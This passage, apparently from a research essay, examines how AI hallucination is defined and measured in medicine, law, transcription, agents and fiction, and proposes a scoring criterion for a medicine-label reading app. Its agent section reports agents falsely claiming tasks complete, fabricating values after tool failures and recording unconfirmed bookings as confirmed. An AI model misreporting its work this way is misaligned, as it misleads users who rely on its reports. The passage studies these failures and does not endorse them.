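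The GPs often disagreed, partly because some record everything and others only the most important facts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.54 for the number of incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions. One doctor wrote that a diabetic patient didn't check their blood sugar at home, though the patient never said so. Two of the five GPs marked this as incorrect. The study's lead clinician found no error in the note and attributed the sentence to the doctor's own inference.

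### Medical advice

Advice is harder to check than a note because a recommendation is neither true nor false. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models' advice with specialists' judgement. Its benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases based on questions that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, and ten variants of each case with changes that shouldn't affect the advice. The benchmark first appeared in December 2025, and the results below come from the 2026 revision.

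Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. A doctor should take an action that scores 7 or more, and not recommending it is a *harm of omission*. A doctor should not take an action that scores 3 or less, and recommending it is a *harm of commission*. Actions in between are uncertain and count as neither kind of harm. The harm is mild for scores of 3 and 7, moderate for 2 and 8, and severe for 1 and 9, but it counts as severe only if all three physicians gave that score.

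For example, leaving out the standard antibiotic for a simple urinary infection would be an error of omission, while prescribing opioids for the pain would be an error of commission.

Wu and colleagues' main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had an error that could cause severe harm, and the clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. It could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any real system, even though it would never hallucinate.

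Advice can also be harmful without containing a false claim. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab but wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro also recognised that the reaction was severe, but recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication. The main fault in Gemini's answer is the recommendation, which someone checking only the facts could miss.

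The share of omissions is large partly because Wu and colleagues expect a complete plan, and their automatic grader often counts an action as omitted if the answer implies it without stating it. Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a reminder. But in a randomised study of 101 physicians, those with access to GPT-5.4 often left out good recommendations that the model had given them, even though they wrote better plans than those without AI.

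### Legal research

Lawyers need answers that are correct and supported by the sources cited. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer hallucinated if it contains a false statement or falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. Suppose a lawyer asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes" with a citation of *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate. "Yes" with a citation of *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is hallucinated, even though the answer is true. "Yes" without a citation is incomplete.

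They put about 200 questions to three commercial research tools in spring 2024. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

| Tool | Tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated, of all answers | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | March–April | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | March–April | 20% | 62% | 18% | 47% |
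| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | May | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on a smaller collection of documents than Lexis+ AI, usually gave an incomplete answer, and nearly half of its complete answers were wrong or misattributed. The two tools look about equally reliable when all answers are counted, including incomplete ones. These figures are more than two years old, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool shortly after the test.

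LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". The claim could be true if it meant only that the links led to real documents. By that standard, Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would never hallucinate. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real case that another judge had decided.

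A later paper, *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), confuses the two standards. It reports that Magesh and colleagues found fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses, but that range also includes responses with false statements or real cases that don't support the claim. The share with invented cases is therefore smaller, possibly much smaller.

Misused sources are common in court filings too. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which include a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that became famous for ChatGPT's invented precedents.

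An answer can be wrong for the user even when the cited source supports it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A tool answers yes and correctly quotes a real rule that sets a 30-day limit. But the next part of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, as it is in this case.

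Magesh and colleagues' definition should catch this error because it covers citations of inapplicable sources. Checking only that the rule exists would miss it. Taranukhin and Shwartz want evaluators to record the jurisdiction, the date, the stage of the case and the authority of each source. Authority matters because a dissenting opinion, for instance, is a real source but doesn't state the law. They also count a blanket refusal as a failure when the tool could have given the user some well-supported guidance.

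### Speech transcription

Researchers judge a transcript against the sound recording and usually reserve "hallucination" for words that have nothing to do with it. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) told annotators to mark text with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. Missing words and mishearings don't count. If a speaker reports a profit of fifteen million and the transcript has "fifty million", the error is not a hallucination, even though it could badly mislead an investor.

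Under the general definition that Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose, any wrong word in a transcript could count as a hallucination, since including it implies that the speaker said it. That would group mishearings with invented words, which may have different causes.

HALAS, released in June 2026, covers seven transcription systems and 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls. Between 21.4% and 43.8% of each system's transcripts contained a hallucination. These rates are much higher than users should expect, because the researchers chose clips on which the systems disagreed. More than half of the hallucinations came from each system's ten most common phrases, which included "thank you" and "okay".

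An extra "okay" is usually harmless, so Barański and colleagues also sorted hallucinations by severity. Minor ones have little impact, moderate ones partly obscure the meaning or shift the context, and severe ones contradict or change the meaning. Nvidia's Parakeet and Canary systems hallucinated on nearly the same share of clips, 33.7% and 33.6%, but Parakeet's hallucinations were mainly minor, while more than 38% of Canary's were severe.

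GPT-4o mini assigned the severity labels. It judged each hallucination five times and usually gave the same label, but this consistency doesn't show that people would agree with the labels. There is some reason to doubt that they would. When Barański and colleagues asked the same model to detect hallucinations by comparing transcripts with the correct text, only 30% of the transcripts it flagged contained one.

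The usual measure of transcription errors, the word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said. It counts all errors equally, however serious they are. Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in transcripts with rates as low as 6.25%, or one error in 16 words. If that error is an added "not", the transcript has a low error rate but the opposite meaning.

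### Software agents

A software agent can fail through its actions as well as its text. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's actions against three references: the user's instructions, the record of earlier steps, and what the agent can currently observe, such as a web page. An action conflicts with these references if, for example, the agent clicks a Submit button that isn't on the page or repeats a step already recorded as finished.

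In one example, an agent has to send messages about passwords to two colleagues, Mike and Mark. After writing to Mike, it tries to open its chat with Mark, but the click fails and the screen still shows the chat with Mike. The agent acts as if Mark's chat were open and sends Mark's password to Mike. Every word of the message might be true, so a fact-checker who read only the text would miss a serious leak.

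Zhang, Sun and colleagues, like Liu, Gangal and colleagues, separate hallucinated actions from other wrong actions. An agent isn't hallucinating if it picks the wrong button because it lacks knowledge of the software, though either kind of error may do the user the same harm, such as losing a file.

To compare models, researchers froze agents' work just before a likely mistake and asked each model for the next step. Among the models with complete results, the share of these steps that were hallucinations ranged from 29.0% to 44.2%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the situations were meant to cause mistakes, so the figures don't show how often current agents fail. Another model, o4-mini, judged the steps and agreed with human judgments on about 76% of a sample of 160.

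People who delegate work to an agent often see only its final report. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), Advani calls it "false success" when an agent claims that a task is complete but the state of the system contradicts the claim. Rates of false success ranged from 13% to 89% across models. On one benchmark, the rate was 44–52% in ordinary settings but 3% where an independent process could verify the agent's actions.

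The harm depends on what the agent or the user does next. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an email that promised an attached handbook but had no attachment. The recipient would probably notice. In another example, an agent entered a travel booking in a calendar as confirmed without having confirmed it, and the traveller might not find out until the day of the flight.

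The software around the model also affects these failures. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. If the tool's reply clearly signalled the failure, the agents reported it honestly.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), some models wrote a request to use a tool and a final answer at the same time. The test software accepted the answer and stopped before the tool ran. The model had still made up the result, but different software could have made it wait for the tool's output.

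### Fiction

A novelist who asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper wants an invented character. No source supports the keeper's name or childhood, so under a rule against unsupported content the whole story would count as a failure. Interconnects argues that unexpected output is much of the appeal of chatbots as entertainment, although it can be harmful in healthcare.

In fiction, the reference can be the story so far. If a character is an only child in the first chapter and visits her sister in the third, the model has contradicted an established fact. The model can still give her a dog if nothing in the story rules one out. Liu, Gangal and colleagues' definition suits this case well if the story so far is taken as the reference world, because it treats unsettled claims as unknown rather than false.

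Some contradictions, however, are deliberate. The keeper may be lying about her family, or the author may want an unreliable narrator. An evaluator needs to know what the author intended before calling the sister a mistake. Real-world facts can matter too, for instance if the author wants the lamp to burn a fuel that lighthouses used in 1850.

A story can also fail by ignoring the user's request. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) calls this "intent hallucination", which includes leaving out part of a request and responding to something the user never asked for. One test in the paper asks for a four-stanza poem with exactly seven words in every line. A poem with eight-word lines would fail this test even if it made no false claims.

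To score an answer, they divide the request into conditions and weight each one as mandatory, important or optional:

score = 10 × weight of the conditions met ÷ weight of all conditions

These categories, which make subjects mandatory, quantities important and exclusions optional, can give odd results. Suppose a parent asks for a bedtime story about a dog called Max, in under 300 words, in which nobody dies. If the weights were 3, 2 and 1, a story within the word limit in which Max dies would score 8.3 out of 10, while a story over the limit in which he lives would score 6.7, even though most parents would prefer the second.

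### Reiter's case against yes-or-no labels

Reiter's first reason for rejecting yes-or-no labels is that hallucinations differ in severity, as in the example of the vomiting patient. A system with more hallucinations can be the better choice if fewer of them do damage. He points out that evaluators in other fields already use levels of severity. For example, a study of tourism texts separates errors with low, medium and high business impact.

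He is also concerned about statements that are true but misleading. A basketball report read, "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Moramarco and colleagues found a similar problem in a medical note that described a patient as "not working". The patient had been off sick for a few days, but the note suggested they were unemployed.

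Reiter would count a statement as a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something false. This rule would cover both examples, but the result depends on the reader, since a Grizzlies fan would know that Thomas didn't play for the team. The rule is broader but still yes-or-no. An evaluator could instead report how many readers drew the wrong conclusion.

Wording can also cause borderline cases. Readers disagreed about whether "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" was true, because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. A tourist attraction 10 km away may be "close" to someone with a car but not to someone on foot. A single label for such cases doesn't show that people disagree about what the words mean.

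Contradictions are easier to label. If a medical note contains both "no family history of bowel issues" and "father has history of colon cancer", an evaluator can tell that at least one statement is wrong without knowing which.

Evaluators can record both a yes-or-no label and a severity rating, so that readers who care only about serious errors can ignore the rest. Yes-or-no labels are still simpler to apply, and evaluators may also disagree about severity.

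### Ten mild errors or one severe one

NOHARM weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. The table applies these weights to two imaginary systems that answer the same questions.

| | Mild errors | Severe errors | Number of errors | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| System B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 24 = 26 |

System B makes fewer errors but has the worse total. Its total is worse whenever a severe error counts for more than eight mild ones, so the exact weight of 24 isn't essential. If a severe error counted for only four, System B would score 6 and look better.

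NOHARM's own score is more complicated than this sum because it combines the weighted share of a model's recommendations that are appropriate with the weighted share of appropriate actions that the model recommends. Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions. Omitting one would cause severe harm, so it has a weight of 24, and omitting any of the other six would cause mild harm, so each has a weight of 1. A model that recommends only the six minor actions includes 86% of the appropriate actions but scores 20% (6 ÷ 30) on the second share. A model that recommends only the vital action scores 80%.

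Specialists decided which harms were severe, but Wu and colleagues chose the weights. They looked for weights that could change slightly with little effect on the ranking of models, and took the lowest that met their target. This is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A hospital therefore shouldn't use the ratio to decide how many mild harms to accept to prevent a severe one.

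It also matters who judges the errors. NOHARM's specialists, most of them from academic medical centres, rated only medical harm to the patient and ignored cost. A patient who has to pay for an unnecessary scan might consider it a worse error than the specialists did. Moramarco and colleagues' test of legal liability is closer to a clinic's concerns, and it could miss an error that frightens a patient but would never lead to a lawsuit.

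In law, Demir asks models to pick the ruling that a court cited a case for, or to answer that none of the options fits. He removed the right option from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions. He knows of no empirical estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check by a lawyer, so he tries counting it as 1, 5 and 10 times as bad, and the choice can change which model looks better.

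Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, wrongly picked a ruling on 30.1% of those 1,670 questions, compared with 37.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a difference of about 129 wrong citations. But Jev also abstained on 26.2% of the questions that did have a right option, and Gemini on fewer than 8%, so Jev caused at least 660 more unnecessary checks. If only these two kinds of error count, Jev is the better choice when a wrong citation is more than about five to seven times as bad as an unnecessary check. A lawyer filing a brief might well consider it that bad, while a student looking for a starting point might not.

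Taranukhin and Shwartz also propose a veto for some errors. If a tool states an unsupported deadline as settled law in a high-risk case, its answer scores zero for how it handled the request, however good the rest is. This avoids having to weigh helpful sentences against a missed appeal, but someone still has to decide which errors deserve a veto.

Evaluators could publish the number of errors at each level of severity, so that a patient, a hospital and an insurer could each weight them differently. All three would still depend on the evaluator's judgement of how severe each error was.

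## Should the definition change with the context, or only the criteria for failure?

A medical note and a short story need different rules for failure, but "hallucination" could still mean the same thing in both. Some researchers want a single definition for every use, while others want each field to write its own. A compromise is to keep a fixed core definition but vary the reference, the rules about omissions and the severity weights with the use. This compromise has the best case, because evaluators can compare counts under the core definition across uses and still judge each system by what matters to its users. But it gives developers more settings to choose in their own favour, so it needs safeguards.

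### One definition for every use

Kim and colleagues want everyone to reserve "hallucination" for confident wrong answers, because an admission of doubt gives the reader a reason to check. Of the 91 papers they audited, all with "hallucination" in the title, 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

The choice can affect how developers interpret detector scores. When Kim and colleagues retested methods for detecting hallucinations, the methods flagged answers that expressed uncertainty more often than they flagged confident errors. A developer might buy a detector because it scores well at catching "hallucinations", then find that it works best on answers that already express uncertainty.

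Liu and colleagues also want one definition, but theirs lets the evaluator choose the reference and decide which source takes precedence when sources conflict. They argue that a shared definition is useful even though engineers have already developed separate remedies for summarisers, question-answering systems and agents without agreeing on one, because it helps explain why a remedy works for one task and not another. For example, retrieving documents greatly reduces errors on factual questions, where the truth is in the documents, but barely helps with running code, where the truth is the current state of the program.

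Researchers could give that explanation by stating the reference for each task, without agreeing on what "hallucination" means. A better argument for a shared definition is that it would make results easier to compare. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that only 29 of the 103 papers they reviewed followed an existing framework. The papers that measured hallucination used 25 different statistical metrics and 18 datasets or models built for the purpose. It would be very hard to combine such results to find out whether models are improving.

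A single definition is less useful to users. Reiter's objection to yes-or-no labels applies here, because a single count doesn't separate serious errors from trivial ones. Müller and colleagues make the related complaint that researchers have become more precise about what hallucination is and how often it occurs, but have largely not measured what users make of it.

### A definition for each field

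In nuclear medicine, a scanner maps a radioactive tracer inside the patient's body. AI programs can clean up noisy scans, which could let doctors use less radiation. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025) recommends defining hallucinations in this field narrowly, as AI-generated abnormalities or artefacts that look realistic but are false when compared with a reference scan.

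Those who want the definition to change with the context argue that some creativity is acceptable in a chatbot but not in a medical scan. The typical errors also differ. Programs that clean up scans rarely add an organ, but they sometimes add a small lesion that looks real. Evaluators using a definition written for medical imaging would know to look for such lesions.

However, the definition excludes a program that replaces a real lesion with normal tissue. Xia and colleagues classify this as a general error, although they note that some other imaging researchers count it as hallucination. Suppose two programs each clean up 1,000 scans. Program A adds four false lesions and erases none, while Program B adds none and erases ten real ones. Program B has a hallucination rate of zero, but some patients whose lesions it erased might not get the treatment they need. A hospital that received only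 the hallucination rates would probably choose Program B, while one that received the counts of both added and erased lesions could consider this risk.

Separate definitions can make results harder to compare. Studies within a field can still disagree, as the imaging studies do. Nobody has to choose between a scan cleaner and a legal research tool, but many buyers use one general-purpose model for medical notes, legal questions and customer emails, and they need to know whether it invents things more often in one job than in another.

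### A fixed core with different criteria

Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration come close to the compromise in *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025). They define a hallucination as a plausible error for every kind of device. They call it impactful if it makes the device perform worse at its task, and benign if it has no significant effect.

They illustrate the definition with CT scans of the abdomen. In one scan, lines run across the image because the scanner covered only a limited range of angles. Doctors can easily see these lines and trace them to the scanner. In another, an AI program sharpened a low-resolution scan and added two loops of bowel that the patient doesn't have. A doctor can find the loops only by comparing the image with a full scan. Both errors are impactful, but only the extra bowel is a hallucination.

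Granstedt and colleagues single out plausible errors because doctors' experience and existing safeguards may not catch them. A device that makes fewer impactful errors could therefore lead to worse results for patients if those errors look real.

The core of their definition isn't really fixed. An error that is obvious to a radiologist may fool a patient, so it would be a hallucination for the patient but not for the radiologist. They leave it to later studies to decide how plausible an error must be to count. They also warn that a benign hallucination can become impactful if someone uses the information later. For example, a note that wrongly says a patient's wife has diabetes might do no harm until a doctor relies on it for their child's family history.

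The core definition would be more stable if it left plausibility out. A claim would count as a hallucination if the stated reference contradicts it or doesn't support it, and evaluators would report the two counts separately. Anyone who follows Liu and colleagues' formal test could use only the count of contradicted claims, and anyone who follows Maynez and colleagues could add the unsupported ones. The criteria for each use could then specify whether unsupported claims, such as the "2016" in the London summary, count as failures. For fiction, they could be excluded.

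The failure criterion, which can change with the use, would then cover plausibility, hedging, omissions and severity. If the scan cleaner erased a lesion, that would count as a failure whether or not anyone called it a hallucination.

### Who chooses the settings?

In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patient records in at least four of the state's hospitals. According to Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) reports that Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate", and gives the two limits as 0.001% and 1 per 100,000, which are equal.

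The attorney general alleged that these claims may have been false, misleading or deceptive, and Pieces denied any wrongdoing. The company paid nothing, but Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) explains that Pieces took on obligations for five years, including disclosing what any such metric means and how the company calculated it. Healthcare IT News adds that Pieces can hire an independent auditor instead.

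As quoted in these accounts, the advertised rate could be per 100,000 claims or per 100,000 summaries. If it is per 100,000 claims, and a summary makes 50 of them, then as many as one summary in about 2,000 could contain a severe hallucination. If it is per 100,000 summaries, the limit is one in 100,000. A company can also exclude errors it considers mild, because the rate covers only "severe" hallucinations, and it can exclude omissions by not counting them as hallucinations.

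This case shows a weakness of the compromise, since severity weights give a developer one more way to improve its figures. A single definition would remove only some of this freedom, because the developer could still choose the reference, the prompts and the total. Disclosure helps under any of the three approaches. It would help more to publish the unweighted counts alongside any weighted score, and to have someone other than the developer, such as the hospital, set the severity levels before the test.

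### Which disputes would change a decision?

A dispute is about words if, once everyone could see all the error counts, nobody would choose a different system, release a different product or give users a different warning. Whether to call an erased lesion a "hallucination" or a "general error" is a dispute about words, as long as someone counts it. The same is true of choosing between "hallucination" and "fabrication", or between "benign hallucination" and "harmless mistake".

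Other disputes would change what people do:

- **The reference.** A clinic that checks notes only against an automatic transcript may approve a system that repeats the transcript's mistakes.
- **Omissions.** Counting them could reverse the choice between the two scan cleaners.
- **Hedged errors.** If these don't count, a developer can lower its rate by teaching a model to add "possibly" to wrong answers.
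- **The cost of a wrong answer compared with no answer.** This determines how often a model should abstain.

The definition of "hallucination" matters when a contract, an advertisement or a law attaches consequences to the word. If a supplier promises a hospital "no hallucinations" and the contract uses Xia and colleagues' definition, the promise doesn't cover lesions that the model erases.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

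In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests state how sure a model should be before it answers. The evaluator chooses a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays if this is greater than 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives

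p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The left side simplifies to p − t, so answering pays only if p > t.

| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

An evaluator can derive t from the stakes. Let G be what the user gains from a right answer, compared with getting no answer, and let C be what the user loses from a wrong one. Answering is worthwhile if pG > (1 − p)C, which means that

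t = C ÷ (G + C)

If naming the wrong colour for a T-shirt does a quarter as much harm as naming the right colour does good, t is 0.2. If misreading a dose does 99 times as much harm as reading it correctly does good, t is 0.99. The threshold also depends on what the user can do without an answer. For the same label, t should be high for someone who can easily ask a pharmacist, and somewhat lower for someone with nobody to ask, because that person gains more from the app.

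Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds, as long as they are stated in the test. Their objection is weaker when a test covers only one application and one group of users.

With a single t, all wrong answers still count the same. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing a lift's capacity limit. For a sign that gives such a limit, too high a number is particularly dangerous.

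The rule can also be applied to the SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. If a wrong answer costs L points, their scores per 100 questions are

o4-mini: 24 − 75L

gpt-5-thinking-mini: 22 − 26L

The older o4-mini scores higher only while 2 > 49L, so L, the penalty for a wrong answer, has to be less than about 0.04 of the reward for a right one. That corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 4%, which would suit someone willing to act on an answer that is almost certainly wrong. If L is above about 0.85, both models score below zero, and a model that always abstained would beat them.

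### Models that know the price

This calculation assumes that the models would give the same answers under any scoring rule, but a model that is told the rule may answer differently. Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA again on o4-mini and the newer model, which they now call GPT-5-mini. They first asked the questions without mentioning the scoring, then told the models that abstaining would earn nothing and that they should always guess.

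| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, rule not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, rule not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini without the rule but more accurate when given it. So o4-mini's small lead came from guessing more often, and it disappeared once both models were guessing.

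Models respond less well to high stakes. Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models in late 2025. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Small models may barely respond to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. With the threshold t at 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the option to abstain, not to the penalty for a mistake. Even when Moon gave them the probability that an answer was right, they hardly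 compared it with the threshold.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the open model Gemma 27B abstained more as the threshold rose, but gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about two thirds of a point in the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled form of the same rule, cautions that the rule is only an incentive and doesn't ensure that a model knows how likely it is to be right.

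An evaluator should therefore test an app with the instructions it will use, and check that it abstains more when t rises. Another option, which Moon also tried, is for separate software to estimate how likely each answer is to be right and block those below the threshold. This method guarantees that the system never answers more questions at a higher threshold, but the estimates have to suit the task. When Moon adjusted them on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the method did worse at t = 0.75 than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain". Software for medicine labels would need to be adjusted on photographs of medicine labels.

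### A criterion for reading medicine labels

Suppose a blind person photographs a packet of tablets and asks an app about it. The criterion proposed here follows the compromise by combining a core count of hallucinations with extra rules for this use. Pharmacists and blind users should revise its initial levels and numbers before anyone relies on it.

To check whether the app's claims are true, two people copy the reference text from the packet itself, because a photograph may not show all of it. They also record which words are legible in the photograph, to check whether the app had grounds for each claim. If the pharmacy's sticker and the manufacturer's box show different medicines or strengths, the app should report both and tell the user to ask a pharmacist.

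Annotators judge every claim the app makes, including those about the medicine's name, strength, dose, timing, warnings and expiry date. They treat a number and its unit as one claim, since "100 micrograms" is wrong if the packet has "100 milligrams". They label each claim as right, contradicted by the packet, or unsupported by the photograph. A correct guess at hidden text counts as unsupported.

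A hedged answer such as "possibly 200 mg" is still wrong if the strength on the packet is 100 mg, because the listener may remember the number and forget the "possibly". Annotators record the hedge separately. Kim and colleagues would not call this answer a hallucination, but it counts as a failure here. "I can't read the strength" is an abstention because it gives no number.

**Omissions.** The app must answer the question. If the user asks only "What is this?", the app must give the medicine's name and strength. If the user asks how to take it, the app must also give the dose, the timing and any legible warning.

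When part of a label is illegible, the app must identify that part and explain how to take a better picture. Giving a specific value for that part is a failure even if the value is right. Refusing to read legible text is also a failure.

**Severity.** The levels depend on what the user might do next:

| Level | Failures |
|---|---|
| Severe | wrong name, strength, dose or timing; a warning that the app omits or gets wrong |
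| Moderate | wrong expiry date; a missing answer that the photograph could have supplied; no advice on fixing a bad picture |
| Minor | an error that wouldn't affect how anyone uses the medicine, such as the colour of the box |

A guess at hidden text is rated as severely as a wrong value would be, because the user can't tell whether the guess is correct. An answer passes if it has no severe or moderate failure.

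**Agreement.** Two annotators judge each answer independently, and a pharmacist settles any disagreement about a severe failure. Before the main test, the annotators should reach a kappa of at least 0.8 on whether an answer has a severe failure. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each annotator marks 10% of the answers as severe failures, they would agree on 82% by chance, so they would need to agree on about 96.4% to reach a kappa of 0.8. This seems achievable. Zhao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.849 between two annotators who checked planted failures, though both were on the research team. Comparing printed words should also be easier than deciding what a scene implies.

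People should do this grading for now, because GPT-5.4, the most accurate automatic grader in Zhao and colleagues' test, chose its own answer over the reference answer in 94.2% of pairs.

**Figures to report.** The evaluator should publish:

- the number of photographs, and how many were fully legible, partly legible and illegible
- the numbers of contradicted and unsupported claims, and the total number of claims
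- the number of answers with a severe failure, out of all answers and out of those that gave the user information from the label
- the numbers of moderate failures, refusals of legible text, guesses at hidden text and hedged errors
- the annotators' agreement, the version of the app and the instructions it received

By the 3 ÷ n rule, a developer who wanted to rule out a severe failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would need about 3,000 photographs without a severe failure.

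### Three answers about one packet

A packet contains 100 mg tablets of trimethoprim, an antibiotic, and expires in March 2027. In the photograph the name and strength are legible, but the user's thumb covers the expiry date. The user asks, "What are these, how strong are they, and are they in date?" The table gives three possible answers and, for the strength alone, the score under Kalai and colleagues' rule with t at 0.99.

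| Answer | Contradicted claims | Unsupported claims | Score for the strength | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Trimethoprim, 200 mg. Your thumb is over the expiry date. Move it and take another picture." | 1 | 0 | −99 | severe |
| "Trimethoprim, 100 mg. They expire in March 2027." | 0 | 1 | 1 | moderate |
| "Trimethoprim. Please ask a pharmacist about the rest." | 0 | 0 | 0 | moderate |

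All three answers fail, but only the one with the wrong strength is a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' formal test. Under Mickus and colleagues' annotation guide, the guessed date is also a hallucination. The answer that sends the user to a pharmacist contains no hallucination under either, but it leaves out a strength that the app could have read. The scoring rule gives this refusal 0 points whether or not the strength is legible, so it can't replace the rule about legible text.

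Changing "200 mg" to "100 mg" would make the first answer pass, because it handles the hidden date correctly. The harm from the misreading depends on what the user does next. Someone who always takes one tablet at night would still get the right dose. Someone whose doctor told them to take 100 mg might break a tablet in half and get only 50 mg. The evaluator can't know which will happen, so the severity level has to reflect the harm the error could reasonably cause.
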